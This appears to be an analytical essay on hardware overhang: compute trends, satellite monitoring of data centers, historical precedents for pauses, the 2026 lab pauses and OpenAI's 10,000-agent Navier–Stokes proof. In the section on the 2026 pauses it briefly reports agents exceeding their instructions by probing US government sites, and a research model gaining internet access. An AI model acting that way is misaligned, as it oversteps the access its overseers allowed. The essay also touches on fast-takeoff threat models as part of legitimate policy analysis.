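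GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4, and its compute was close to the trend of fivefold growth a year, which predicted about 23 times as much as GPT-4 used. Its capability disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Grok 4 had the most training compute of any known model, but it was not markedly better than smaller models either.

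GPT-5 then did better than GPT-4.5 with about one-sixth of the compute. Such models first learn to predict text, as GPT-3 did, and then practice on problems, many in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In 2025, OpenAI got more from extra practice than from a larger first stage. Epoch AI argued that this could not continue for much more than a year, because the second stage was growing so fast that it would soon make up most of the cost. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

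That forecast was probably right. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but one can estimate it from the number of chips. Each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 30 percent of full speed would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. More precise arithmetic would halve that, and a longer run would raise it. *GPT 6*, a page that tracks the model, dates the first stage of training to about January to July 2026, which would bring the total to about 2.3 × 10²⁷. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 gives about 3.3 × 10²⁷ for September 2026, so GPT-6 Astra was probably on the trend or somewhat below it.

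New data centers have not produced visible jumps in capability on their own. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, its flagship site, but Newman reports that people widely considered the model about equal to Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's main model at the time. SpaceXAI built the largest data centers in record time, but Newman regards the company as a minor player in AI, and Anthropic now uses much of that hardware. A developer's methods seem to have mattered at least as much as its chips.

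Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best candidate for a sudden jump in capability. It set records on tests of software development, and Anthropic restricted access because it was so good at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a less clear gain in the ability to find them. Anthropic did not publish the model's training compute. Outsiders have guessed around 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly on trend, so the model's capabilities seem to have jumped without a sudden increase in hardware.

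A seven-month jump was enough to make a company change how it released a model, though it is much smaller than the jumps in AI Impacts' survey and concerns only one skill. GPT-4.5 doesn't show that size no longer matters, since Mythos and GPT-6 Astra were probably both larger. But nobody in this period could have picked out the most capable model from a list of training runs.

The strongest models at the end of 2026 are hard to compare in this way because their developers publish so little. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that neither had met the standard expected of an employee on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Progress on the index may therefore overstate progress in the ability to do a job, and a jump in either might not appear in the other.

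### What outsiders can see

A gigawatt data center is very hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the size of each site from satellite images, building and pollution permits, company statements and sometimes drone pictures. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of a site's cooling units roughly indicate how much power its chips can use. The estimate is more reliable when a company reveals how many chips it has.

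These methods can give a year or more of warning. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and its estimate for late November 2026 was 1.475 million. Both numbers are Epoch AI's, but the later one is based partly on chip counts from a SpaceX filing to investors. Forecasts already cover sites that should open in 2028, including one in Wisconsin for Microsoft with a planned capacity of 2,263 megawatts.

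Epoch AI's estimates still contain large errors. It says that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, a post by Oracle implied that Abilene had only two buildings running, fewer than Epoch AI had thought. The same month, Epoch AI cut its forecast for a Meta site from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million after an expert explained that some of the buildings were not for AI. Epoch AI also tracks only part of the world's capacity, an estimated 44 percent in September 2026, though it looks for the largest sites first.

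Observers get the least warning when a developer starts with an existing building. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, about four months passed between the first construction work and the first 100,000 chips. Colossus 2 took nearly eight months to reach its first block, and Abilene took 16.

Satellite images also don't show how a company uses its chips. A site looks much the same from above whether it serves customers, runs thousands of small experiments or trains one very large model. Similarly, everyone could see the Burj Khalifa's construction site, but few knew how high the tower would go. The number of chips used for GPT-6 Astra became public only as OpenAI was releasing the model. If OpenAI had used three times as many of its existing chips, outsiders would probably not have found out any earlier.

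## A pause and a restart: the land speed record and the debate over halting AI

A developer may also keep its chips out of large training runs by choice, or because a government has banned such runs. Some people want such a halt to give safety research time to catch up. A common objection is that a halt would create a hardware overhang, because chips would keep improving during it and developers could use all of that improvement at once when it ended.

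On this view, a pause could make AI more dangerous. Safety researchers would have no new models to study during it, and afterward they would have little time with each model before a better one came out. Governments and the public would also have less time to adjust.

Even if AI caught up completely after a pause, it would only return to its old trend, which is a discontinuity of zero on AI Impacts' measure. The objection is therefore about the size of the step.

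### Heninger's search for precedents

Heninger looked for other technologies that had behaved this way, with a clear trend, then a halt, then rapid growth back to the trend. He examined several hundred graphs from AI Impacts' 21 case studies and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced.

When he found that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, had caused the halt, and whether a better input had driven the recovery. An input is something the technology depends on, such as chips for AI or an engine for a fast car.

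The graph of optical fiber capacity looks most like an overhang, but it doesn't meet the requirement of an outside cause. Fiber improved through successive generations of design, most of which needed one major change. The fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and then brought unusually fast growth. Particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by fast ones. Because the causes were technical in both cases, neither is much evidence of what would happen after a ban was lifted.

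Prohibition is a better test, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban completely in 1933. Meanwhile, American industry had become more efficient and other countries had continued to make alcohol, so costs might have fallen suddenly when legal production resumed. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures from before and after Prohibition. But Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had become much cheaper.

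Heninger concludes that this kind of overhang is at least uncommon. His several hundred graphs are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because only a technology halted by an outside event could have shown such an overhang, and he does not report how many were halted.

### The land speed record

His closest match is the land speed record. It passed 200 miles an hour in 1927 and reached about 370 in 1939, when the Second World War stopped such attempts. A new record in 1947 added 24 miles an hour, and the record then barely changed until 1963.

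Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. The military kept the first ones, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. In 1963 a jet car took the record at 407 miles an hour, and two years later the record was about 600.

This is roughly what an overhang should look like, since the engines had improved while the cars had not. But the burst did not bring the record back to its old trend. Between 1927 and 1939 the record rose by about 14 miles an hour each year, and at that rate it would have reached 730 by 1965. The jet cars were therefore about nine years behind that trend, and another long pause followed.

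Whether the 1965 record looks like a jump depends on how much history one includes. From 1939 to 1963 the record rose by about 1.6 miles an hour a year. If that is the trend, the gain over the next two years equaled about 120 years of progress.

The burst came 18 years after the war ended, once people could buy a much better engine. Because the end of the war did not set it off, the case is an imperfect model of a ban that ends on a known date. Heninger also points out that little depended on the record. The most expensive cars built to break it cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and if the record had mattered more, somebody might have used a jet engine earlier. AI companies have far more money and far stronger reasons to hurry, so they would probably take much less than 18 years to use whatever capacity a ban had left them.

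### Why bans rarely end in a burst

Heninger suggests several reasons why he found so few examples. One is that temporary bans tend to last. The people who got a ban passed are usually still there when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer and less influential. When a ban does end, other restrictions often remain. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.

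His evidence on repeal is mixed. He cites Zach Freitas-Groff, who found that about 40 percent of policies that American states adopted in close referendums were still in force a century later. That is a high share for policies that barely passed, but most did not last that long, so a government that wants to pause AI cannot count on its ban being permanent.

Another reason is that a ban drives away money and people. Investors fund young technologies because they expect large future profits, and a ban makes those profits look much less likely. Investors might return quickly once the ban ended, but skilled workers would take longer to replace, especially if several years of students had chosen other careers.

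An AI ban would also reduce demand for chips. Record-breaking cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers were unaffected when the cars stopped improving. But AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. If AI developers stopped buying, chipmakers would invest less and their chips would improve more slowly.

Heninger adds a comparison with nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until new safety rules made reactors more expensive. If an overhang had been building up since then, one could extend the 1960s trend and expect looser rules to make nuclear power about a million times cheaper. Nobody expects that, and people who want looser rules hope that costs might fall by a factor of ten. Heninger acknowledges that the trend might have ended anyway, so the comparison mainly shows how odd the overhang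 reasoning looks when applied to another industry.

### Other buyers for the same chips

A reader of his post on AI Impacts' blog replied that most technologies progress through research on the technology itself, which stops during a ban. But AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper even then. If that is right, past technologies are a poor guide and AI is unusually prone to overhang.

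The reply holds only if chips would keep improving without AI developers' money. Commenters on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* defended this assumption. One pointed out that Nvidia originally made graphics chips for video games, and that people would still want chips to run existing AI models even if nobody could train larger ones. The post's author doubted that Nvidia would plan without considering what its largest customers were going to buy.

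The video-game part of this argument is weaker now, because AI uses so much of the world's chip production that games could not fill the gap. The point about existing models is stronger. OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers in 2025, and a limit on training runs would leave that demand in place, though a ban that also stopped companies from selling AI would remove it.

Another commenter thought the most anyone could realistically hope for was a pause in training the largest models, with all other research continuing. He estimated that about 90 percent of the overhang problem would then remain. The figure is a guess, but he has identified a real difficulty for supporters of a pause, which is that a narrow ban is easier to pass than a broad one but leaves more unused capacity.

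### Warships after the naval treaties

Another reader offered Heninger a precedent from the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers had agreed at the Washington Naval Conference to stop building new fleets of battleships, and the treaty limits ended in 1936. The United States then built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, many of them small. According to one set of figures, its navy's total tonnage rose from 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

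The reader saw a close parallel with AI chips. Few ships were under construction between the wars, but engineers kept making aircraft faster and more powerful, and by 1941 carriers had become far more useful. Counting a small carrier as three-tenths of a large one, he calculated that the United States built over eight times as much carrier strength during the war as it had at the start.

Heninger found that the tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and possibly the Italian one, but for no other great power. A naval history blogger then convinced him that the figures were unreliable. They mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

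The blogger also objected to the explanation, arguing that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that any war with Japan would have had the same effect. The timing supports him, since the treaty limits ended in 1936 but the great increase in tonnage came after 1940. In terms of the spare capacity model, the government suddenly decided to build much closer to its full capacity, as it did with the atomic bomb.

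The case is still relevant to AI. The reader expects that if governments agreed to pause AI, the agreement would probably collapse because of a war or one government's fear of falling behind, and that they would then restart with the biggest budgets they could manage. Countries can also get around a limit before it ends, as they did under the naval treaties. The United States designed better ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weights, and Japan eventually left.

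### A five-year pause in numbers

How much AI could advance suddenly after a pause depends on how much of the growth in training compute comes from better price-performance. Suppose a government bans larger training runs for five years, while price-performance keeps improving by 35 percent a year. After five years, the same money buys about 4.5 times as much computation (1.35⁵). Without the ban, training compute would have risen by a factor of 3,125 (5⁵) if it had kept growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020. To return to the old trend immediately, a developer would have to spend about 700 times as much on one training run as before the pause.

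After a five-year wait, cheaper hardware would thus make up for less than one year of growth at the old rate (ln 4.5 / ln 5 ≈ 0.93). A developer that resumed with its old budget would be about four years behind the trend.

Fivefold growth might not have continued for five more years anyway, so the table also gives slower and faster rates. The slowest is 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast the supply of new AI chips has been growing since 2024.

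| Yearly growth in training compute without a pause | Growth missed in five years | Extra spending needed to catch up | Years of old growth that cheaper chips replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 98 times | 22 times | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 1,024 times | 230 times | 1.1 |
| 5 times | 3,125 times | 700 times | 0.9 |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 1,700 times | 0.8 |

In every row, most of the catch-up has to come from new spending, so a developer could not return to the trend immediately. Spending takes time to turn into working hardware, and Epoch AI estimates that lead times lengthen by about a year with each tenfold increase in compute.

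The result is quite different if companies keep buying chips during the pause to serve customers. Suppose their total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. After five years it is 98 times larger, and a developer that devotes the same share of its capacity to training as before can start a run 98 times larger on the day the ban ends. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about that size, but it took nearly three years and had several models in between.

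Such a run would still be about two years behind a trend of fivefold growth a year, but it would be a very large step with no warning from intermediate models. This is probably the most worrying version of the overhang argument. Cheaper chips account for only a factor of 4.5 of the increase, and continued spending accounts for the other factor of 22. It seems unlikely that customers would pay for so much growth if the models hardly improved for five years. They might for a year or two, since some of them could not get enough computing in early 2026.

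Some estimates of the overhang are much higher. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* considered a three-year pause and arrived at a training run about 32,000 times larger at the end of it. His calculation has three parts:

- Nvidia releases three new generations of chips, each four times as fast as the last, so a fixed budget buys 64 times as much compute.
- Better algorithms contribute another factor of 64.
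- Companies double what they will spend on one run every year, which adds a factor of 8.

The first factor, 64 for chips, is far too high. At 35 percent a year, price-performance improves about 2.5-fold in three years. The commenter based his figure on how quickly two gaming chips run finished models, and he assumed a new generation every year. Replacing 64 with 2.5 reduces the total to about 1,300. He used the same factor for algorithms because he expected them to improve at least as fast as chips. The last factor assumes that companies will be willing to spend more and more while a ban prevents them from earning anything from larger models, which is hard to believe unless they are sure when the ban will end.

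### Whether faster progress now is safer

In 2023 Sam Altman used the overhang argument to support building AGI sooner. He suggested that an early start would leave less unused hardware, which would make the later transition slower and give people more time to adapt. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a pause would increase the chance of a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AIs suddenly become far more capable and gain immense power. According to the essay, a pause would also force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models and drive some research underground or abroad.

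Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely. They reject the case for speed in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the book's online supplement. They describe the hope behind that case as keeping the smartest AIs dependent on most of the world's computers, so that no breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of them.

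They doubt that using up all the hardware would keep progress gradual. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which a thousand copies could run on the same machines. They think there is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses only about 100 watts. Even without such a discovery, the chips that trained a model can run copies of it as soon as training ends.

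The point about training hardware is convincing. Racing ahead might leave less room for a sudden, larger training run, but the hardware to run a great many copies of a model would still exist. The point about discoveries is more speculative, but even an uncertain point weakens Altman's argument, which relied on a smooth transition.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse Altman of inconsistency, because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. The charge is only partly fair, since a company that uses every chip as soon as it arrives leaves no spare training capacity, however many it buys. But Altman had argued that there would be less hardware if AI came early, and AI's success has instead led chipmakers to produce much more, so it is hard to see how going faster could have kept the total down.

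### What a pause gains and loses

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people often treat the overhang as though it canceled the whole benefit of a pause. The direct effect of a five-year pause is five more years. A burst of progress at the end is a side effect, and the post places the burden of proof on anyone who believes the side effect is larger.

Suppose that without a pause, safety researchers would have two years with increasingly powerful models before superintelligence arrives, and that after a five-year pause they would have only six months. The pause would give them five ordinary years of research but take away a year and a half with the powerful models. It would still be worthwhile unless a year with those models is more than about 3.3 times as useful as an ordinary year.

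Some researchers think the difference is that large, because they expect to learn little about dangerous systems from today's models. The post's author replies that even their argument holds only if developers use up the overhang within months. If developers took two years to use it up, safety researchers would lose no time with the powerful models. The author thinks about two years is more likely, since larger runs need new software and experienced staff as well as chips, and a pause would have slowed investment in all of them.

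In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman says a burst requires both that developers can catch up quickly and that the restriction ends suddenly or fails because developers evade it. He thinks developers would catch up partly but not fully. A pause would also interrupt several feedback loops, in which better models bring in revenue and investors, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A company returning from a five-year ban would have missed five years of these benefits, so AI Impacts considers a full recovery even less realistic.

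A government can influence the second condition. A ban might end suddenly because the law expired, a court struck it down, or a rival country made an alarming advance. Stein-Perlman advises lawmakers to plan what follows a limit, for example by raising it gradually or requiring safety tests for large training runs instead. If a limit rose tenfold a year, developers would need two years to close a hundredfold gap, which is only a little faster than the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Governments could also limit the supply of hardware. One commenter preferred delaying new chip factories, because a factory that opens five years late builds up no stock of chips in the meantime.

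A comment on the same AI Impacts post suggests that if developers could not use more compute, they might put more effort into using it efficiently, and some of the methods they found might also work on much larger systems. Removing the limit could then take AI above its old trend, which cheaper chips alone would not do. Gradual limits would not fully address this possibility. Stein-Perlman doubts that a limit would cause much extra work on algorithms, since he does not think companies are holding back on it now. Still, something like this is the most plausible way a pause could cause a true discontinuity.

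### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has since paused some of its own training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on August 18, 2026, gives two reasons for concern: a security incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Gonzales (2026) called the decision a slowdown in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. Axios (August 2026) reported it in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices on problems.

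OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after its agents exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards and expected to have to "hit pause" again. He dates the first pause to July and the decision to pause again to September 25. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the second pause from September 20 to October 1 and says it followed a research model gaining limited access to the internet.

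Pauses this short leave almost nothing to catch up on. The table compares them with a delay at Anthropic. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the company has announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training its next model.

| Pause | Length | Improvement in price-performance | Growth missed on a fivefold trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 14 days | 1.2% | 6% |
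| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 0.9% | 5% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | 6 weeks | 3.5% | 20% |
| Hypothetical ban | 5 years | 4.5 times | 3,125 times |

Estimates for GPT-4 vary by more than a factor of two, so nobody outside OpenAI could detect a 5 percent difference in a training run. The idle chips do not add to the overhang either, because a chip that does nothing for eleven days cannot make up that work later on top of its normal work. Only better chips and newly installed ones add to the overhang, and few of either arrive in eleven days.

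These pauses are therefore poor evidence about a long ban. Investors had no time to leave, nobody changed careers, and chip orders presumably continued as before. The pauses were too short for most of the processes that would create an overhang, and for those that lead Heninger to expect little overhang after a ban.

### Slowing down without stopping

The debate in late 2026 is mostly about slowing AI progress rather than halting it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman, who had argued for an early start in 2023, responded favorably. But Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he describes in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as infeasible and undesirable,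 partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise thinks that stopping and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, while a controlled speed might help.

One proposal would keep all the chips in use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then move much of their computing from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing, while the customer share rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

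This avoids idle hardware but still leaves an overhang of capacity that developers could quickly redirect. If a company in the example dropped the plan, it could multiply its research computing by 3.4 as soon as it was willing to turn customers away. At fivefold growth a year, that equals about nine months of growth in compute. In Gan's model, where quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress, the increase would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. While the plan lasted, customers would be paying for new chips, so the amount a company could redirect would keep growing. Returning the compute to research gradually would limit the jump, as it would after a ban.

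Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, goes further, proposing to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. The overhang would matter most then, because a government afraid of losing would be reluctant to restart gradually.

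Meanwhile, people have begun to use "overhang" to argue for slowing down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, applies it to problems that have built up for AI companies because their models improve so fast, including what he calls a capability overhang. These problems are real but unrelated to unused chips. Slower progress would reduce them, which he thinks would also benefit the companies commercially.

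## Turning existing computers to one task: the Navier–Stokes project of 2026

Developers can also move existing chips to a single problem without training a larger model. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to answer a famous question about fluid flow in less than four days. An agent is a running copy of a model that can use tools and work on a task by itself. This project is closer than any of the earlier cases to the original meaning of hardware overhang.

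### Software that arrives after the hardware

*Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, considered an overhang in which computers become cheap long before anyone writes the software for human-level AI. They expected a more abrupt change than if hardware were the obstacle. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) and suggested that copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much larger audience.

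The online post *Counting AGIs* explains why the number of copies matters. If each AGI needs a great deal of computing, only a few can run, and the world hardly changes at first. If each needs little, hundreds of millions of copies might run. A hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce.

AI Impacts thinks that copying only amplifies a jump that has another cause, as its example of the audio player showed. It also expects people to adopt a slightly better program gradually, since they already have one that works. Whether this reply holds depends on what the computers were doing before.

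The early writers imagined AI running on computers that people had bought for other purposes. Today's AI chips already run AI, and each new model usually replaces a somewhat weaker one, which supports AI Impacts' reply. Companies could also run many copies of a model before models could do most kinds of work. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but that they could do only a narrow set of tasks.

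### How many copies the training chips can run

The chips that trained a model can also run copies of it, and for GPT-6 Astra one can estimate how many. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips and can use all of them to run it.
- The chips sit in racks of 72, which makes about 1,390 racks.
- GPT-6 Astra runs as fast as Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's size.
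- A copy reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. For such requests, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that one rack can write 400,000 tokens a second.
- Each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users would accept.

The number of copies is then

1,390 · 400,000 / 35 ≈ 16 million

Epoch AI adjusted its speed estimate to match 111 real experiments with a closely related model, so the figure for the rack is fairly reliable. The amount of text each copy reads is much less certain, and it affects the result enormously. An agent on a long task may have to keep track of a whole library of code or a long unfinished proof, which takes computing time and memory. For these racks, the table uses the decline that Epoch AI estimates for all of Nvidia's newest chips.

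| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per rack per second | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 400,000 | 16 million |
| 25,000 | 120,000 | 4.8 million |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 400,000 |

If GPT-6 Astra takes ten times as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6, each number in the last column falls by a factor of ten, but the lowest is still 40,000. The numbers are so large because a training run has to process trillions of tokens in a few months, while one copy writing 35 tokens a second produces only about 300 million in 100 days.

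### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, modeled as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (a singularity, or blowup). Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, tends to smooth the motion, so a blowup would have to overcome it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

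OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that blowup can happen. The fluid begins at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin, shrinking as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The difficulty was to make the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, since an infinite force would easily produce infinite speed. In the solution, the terms of the equations become enormous but almost cancel, leaving only the smooth force, which the prize rules allow in a proof of blowup. The agents' proof also exists in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

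OpenAI had been training a new model, considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the supposedly easier problems, blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Their solution required no outside force on the fluid.

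OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The researchers had different groups try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each, and shared them with the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The agents produced the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them had started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

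### How much computing it took

OpenAI has published how much the agents wrote but not how many chips they used. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes over the 88 hours, an average of 410,000 a second, or 41 a second for each of 10,000 agents. Some agents joined late, so the combined rate was probably higher toward the end.

If the new model ran as fast as Kimi K2.6 and the agents read little, one rack of 72 chips would almost have been enough. If the agents read the longest texts in the table, the work would have taken 41 racks, or about 3,000 chips, which is 3 percent of the number that trained GPT-6 Astra.

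The cost suggests a larger number of chips. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put it at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, or $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone. He noted that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the new model costs to run. If the true cost was $5 million and an hour on one Blackwell chip costs $5, which is only a guess, the project occupied about 11,000 chips for 88 hours. The number may be larger because the new model is much more expensive to run than Kimi K2.6.

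OpenAI executives said they had devoted enormous computing power to the effort, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Though enormous for mathematics, it was a small share of OpenAI's computing. Even 11,000 of these chips are equivalent to about 28,000 H100s, or 1.6 percent of the computing OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. For comparison, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which comes to about $400 million every 88 hours.

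### How far scale explains the result

A simple model shows how much numbers alone might help. Suppose one agent has a probability p of finding a proof in the time available, and n agents work independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent has a one in 100,000 chance of success, a group of 100 agents has a 0.1 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and a group of 10,000 has about a 10 percent chance. If a better model raises each agent's chance to one in 10,000, the large group's chance rises to 63 percent. A single agent would still almost certainly fail, so someone who tested the two models one agent at a time might see no difference between them.

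AI Impacts' comparison with audio players leaves out the gains from using many chips on one problem. Many agents can work on the same proof, and only one has to find it, whereas a million audio players don't combine to produce better music. Moving chips from scattered uses to one problem can therefore produce a jump in what a project achieves, even without new software. Adoption also isn't gradual when one company owns the chips. OpenAI, for example, replaced its agents' model in the middle of the project.

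The formula is only a rough guide. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes extra agents less useful than the formula implies, while sharing ideas makes them more useful. The formula also applies only when there is a reliable way to recognize success. Lean provides one for mathematics, but 10,000 agents designing a business plan would have no such check.

The evidence from the project is mixed. Navier–Stokes, the harder problem, got far more effort than Euler. If all 10,000 agents had worked on it for the full 88 hours, they would have spent 880,000 agent-hours, about 176 times what the Euler proof took. But about 100 agents had already produced the remarkable Euler proof, which was among the material that the larger group started from.

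The new model was probably at least as important as the number of agents. OpenAI describes the model's performance as a "step change", which was one of the reasons it launched the effort. This fits AI Impacts' view that copies amplify an existing improvement. To separate the two effects, one would need to test 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra or 100 copies of the new model on the same problem. OpenAI has not reported either experiment.

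Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents also relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed over several years. As Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, describes it, the method starts with an ordinary flow and adds a small, local, rapidly varying disturbance. The large flow amplifies the disturbance exponentially but is barely affected by it. Just before blowup, the disturbance takes over, and the method adds a still finer one to it. Repeating this infinitely many times within a finite time produces the singularity. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth.

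The remaining obstacle was smoothing the force. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that experts now widely expected blowup with a smooth force, and probably even with no force. Such a problem suits a large group of agents unusually well because they can try thousands of variations on a promising method. But for research in general, a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* concludes that limits on parallel work could delay very rapid progress, even with millions of virtual researchers.

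### Two mathematicians and a stronger proof

The rumor that started OpenAI's project concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. With help from several AI models, they had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force, but they had not solved a Millennium problem. Buckmaster said progress had been slow for most of the past year, but by August 22 they had a proof that Lean had checked.

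In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, and they and Matei Coiculescu did the same for Euler, according to Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both proofs relied heavily on AI and have Lean versions. For Navier–Stokes, the pair had a computer construct an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This approach differs from the cascade of disturbances, though experts had expected it might work too.

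A blowup without any force is a stronger result than OpenAI's, and it answers the prize question, since a force of zero is smooth. The stronger result came about eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents finished. The lead that 10,000 agents gave OpenAI was very short compared with the 41 years that the Great Eastern held the record for passenger ship length. Competition may have made Alpöge and Buckmaster work faster, and without it the gap might have been longer.

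Alpöge and Buckmaster have not published how much computing they used, and an Anthropic employee could have had access to a great deal, so we can't conclude that a small project did better than a large one. Later in 2026 they also had better models to work with. Alpöge used an internal model to produce an enormous Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem, and how much computing that took is also unknown. These cases do show that specialists who know where to look can get extraordinary results from AI without a project organized like OpenAI's.

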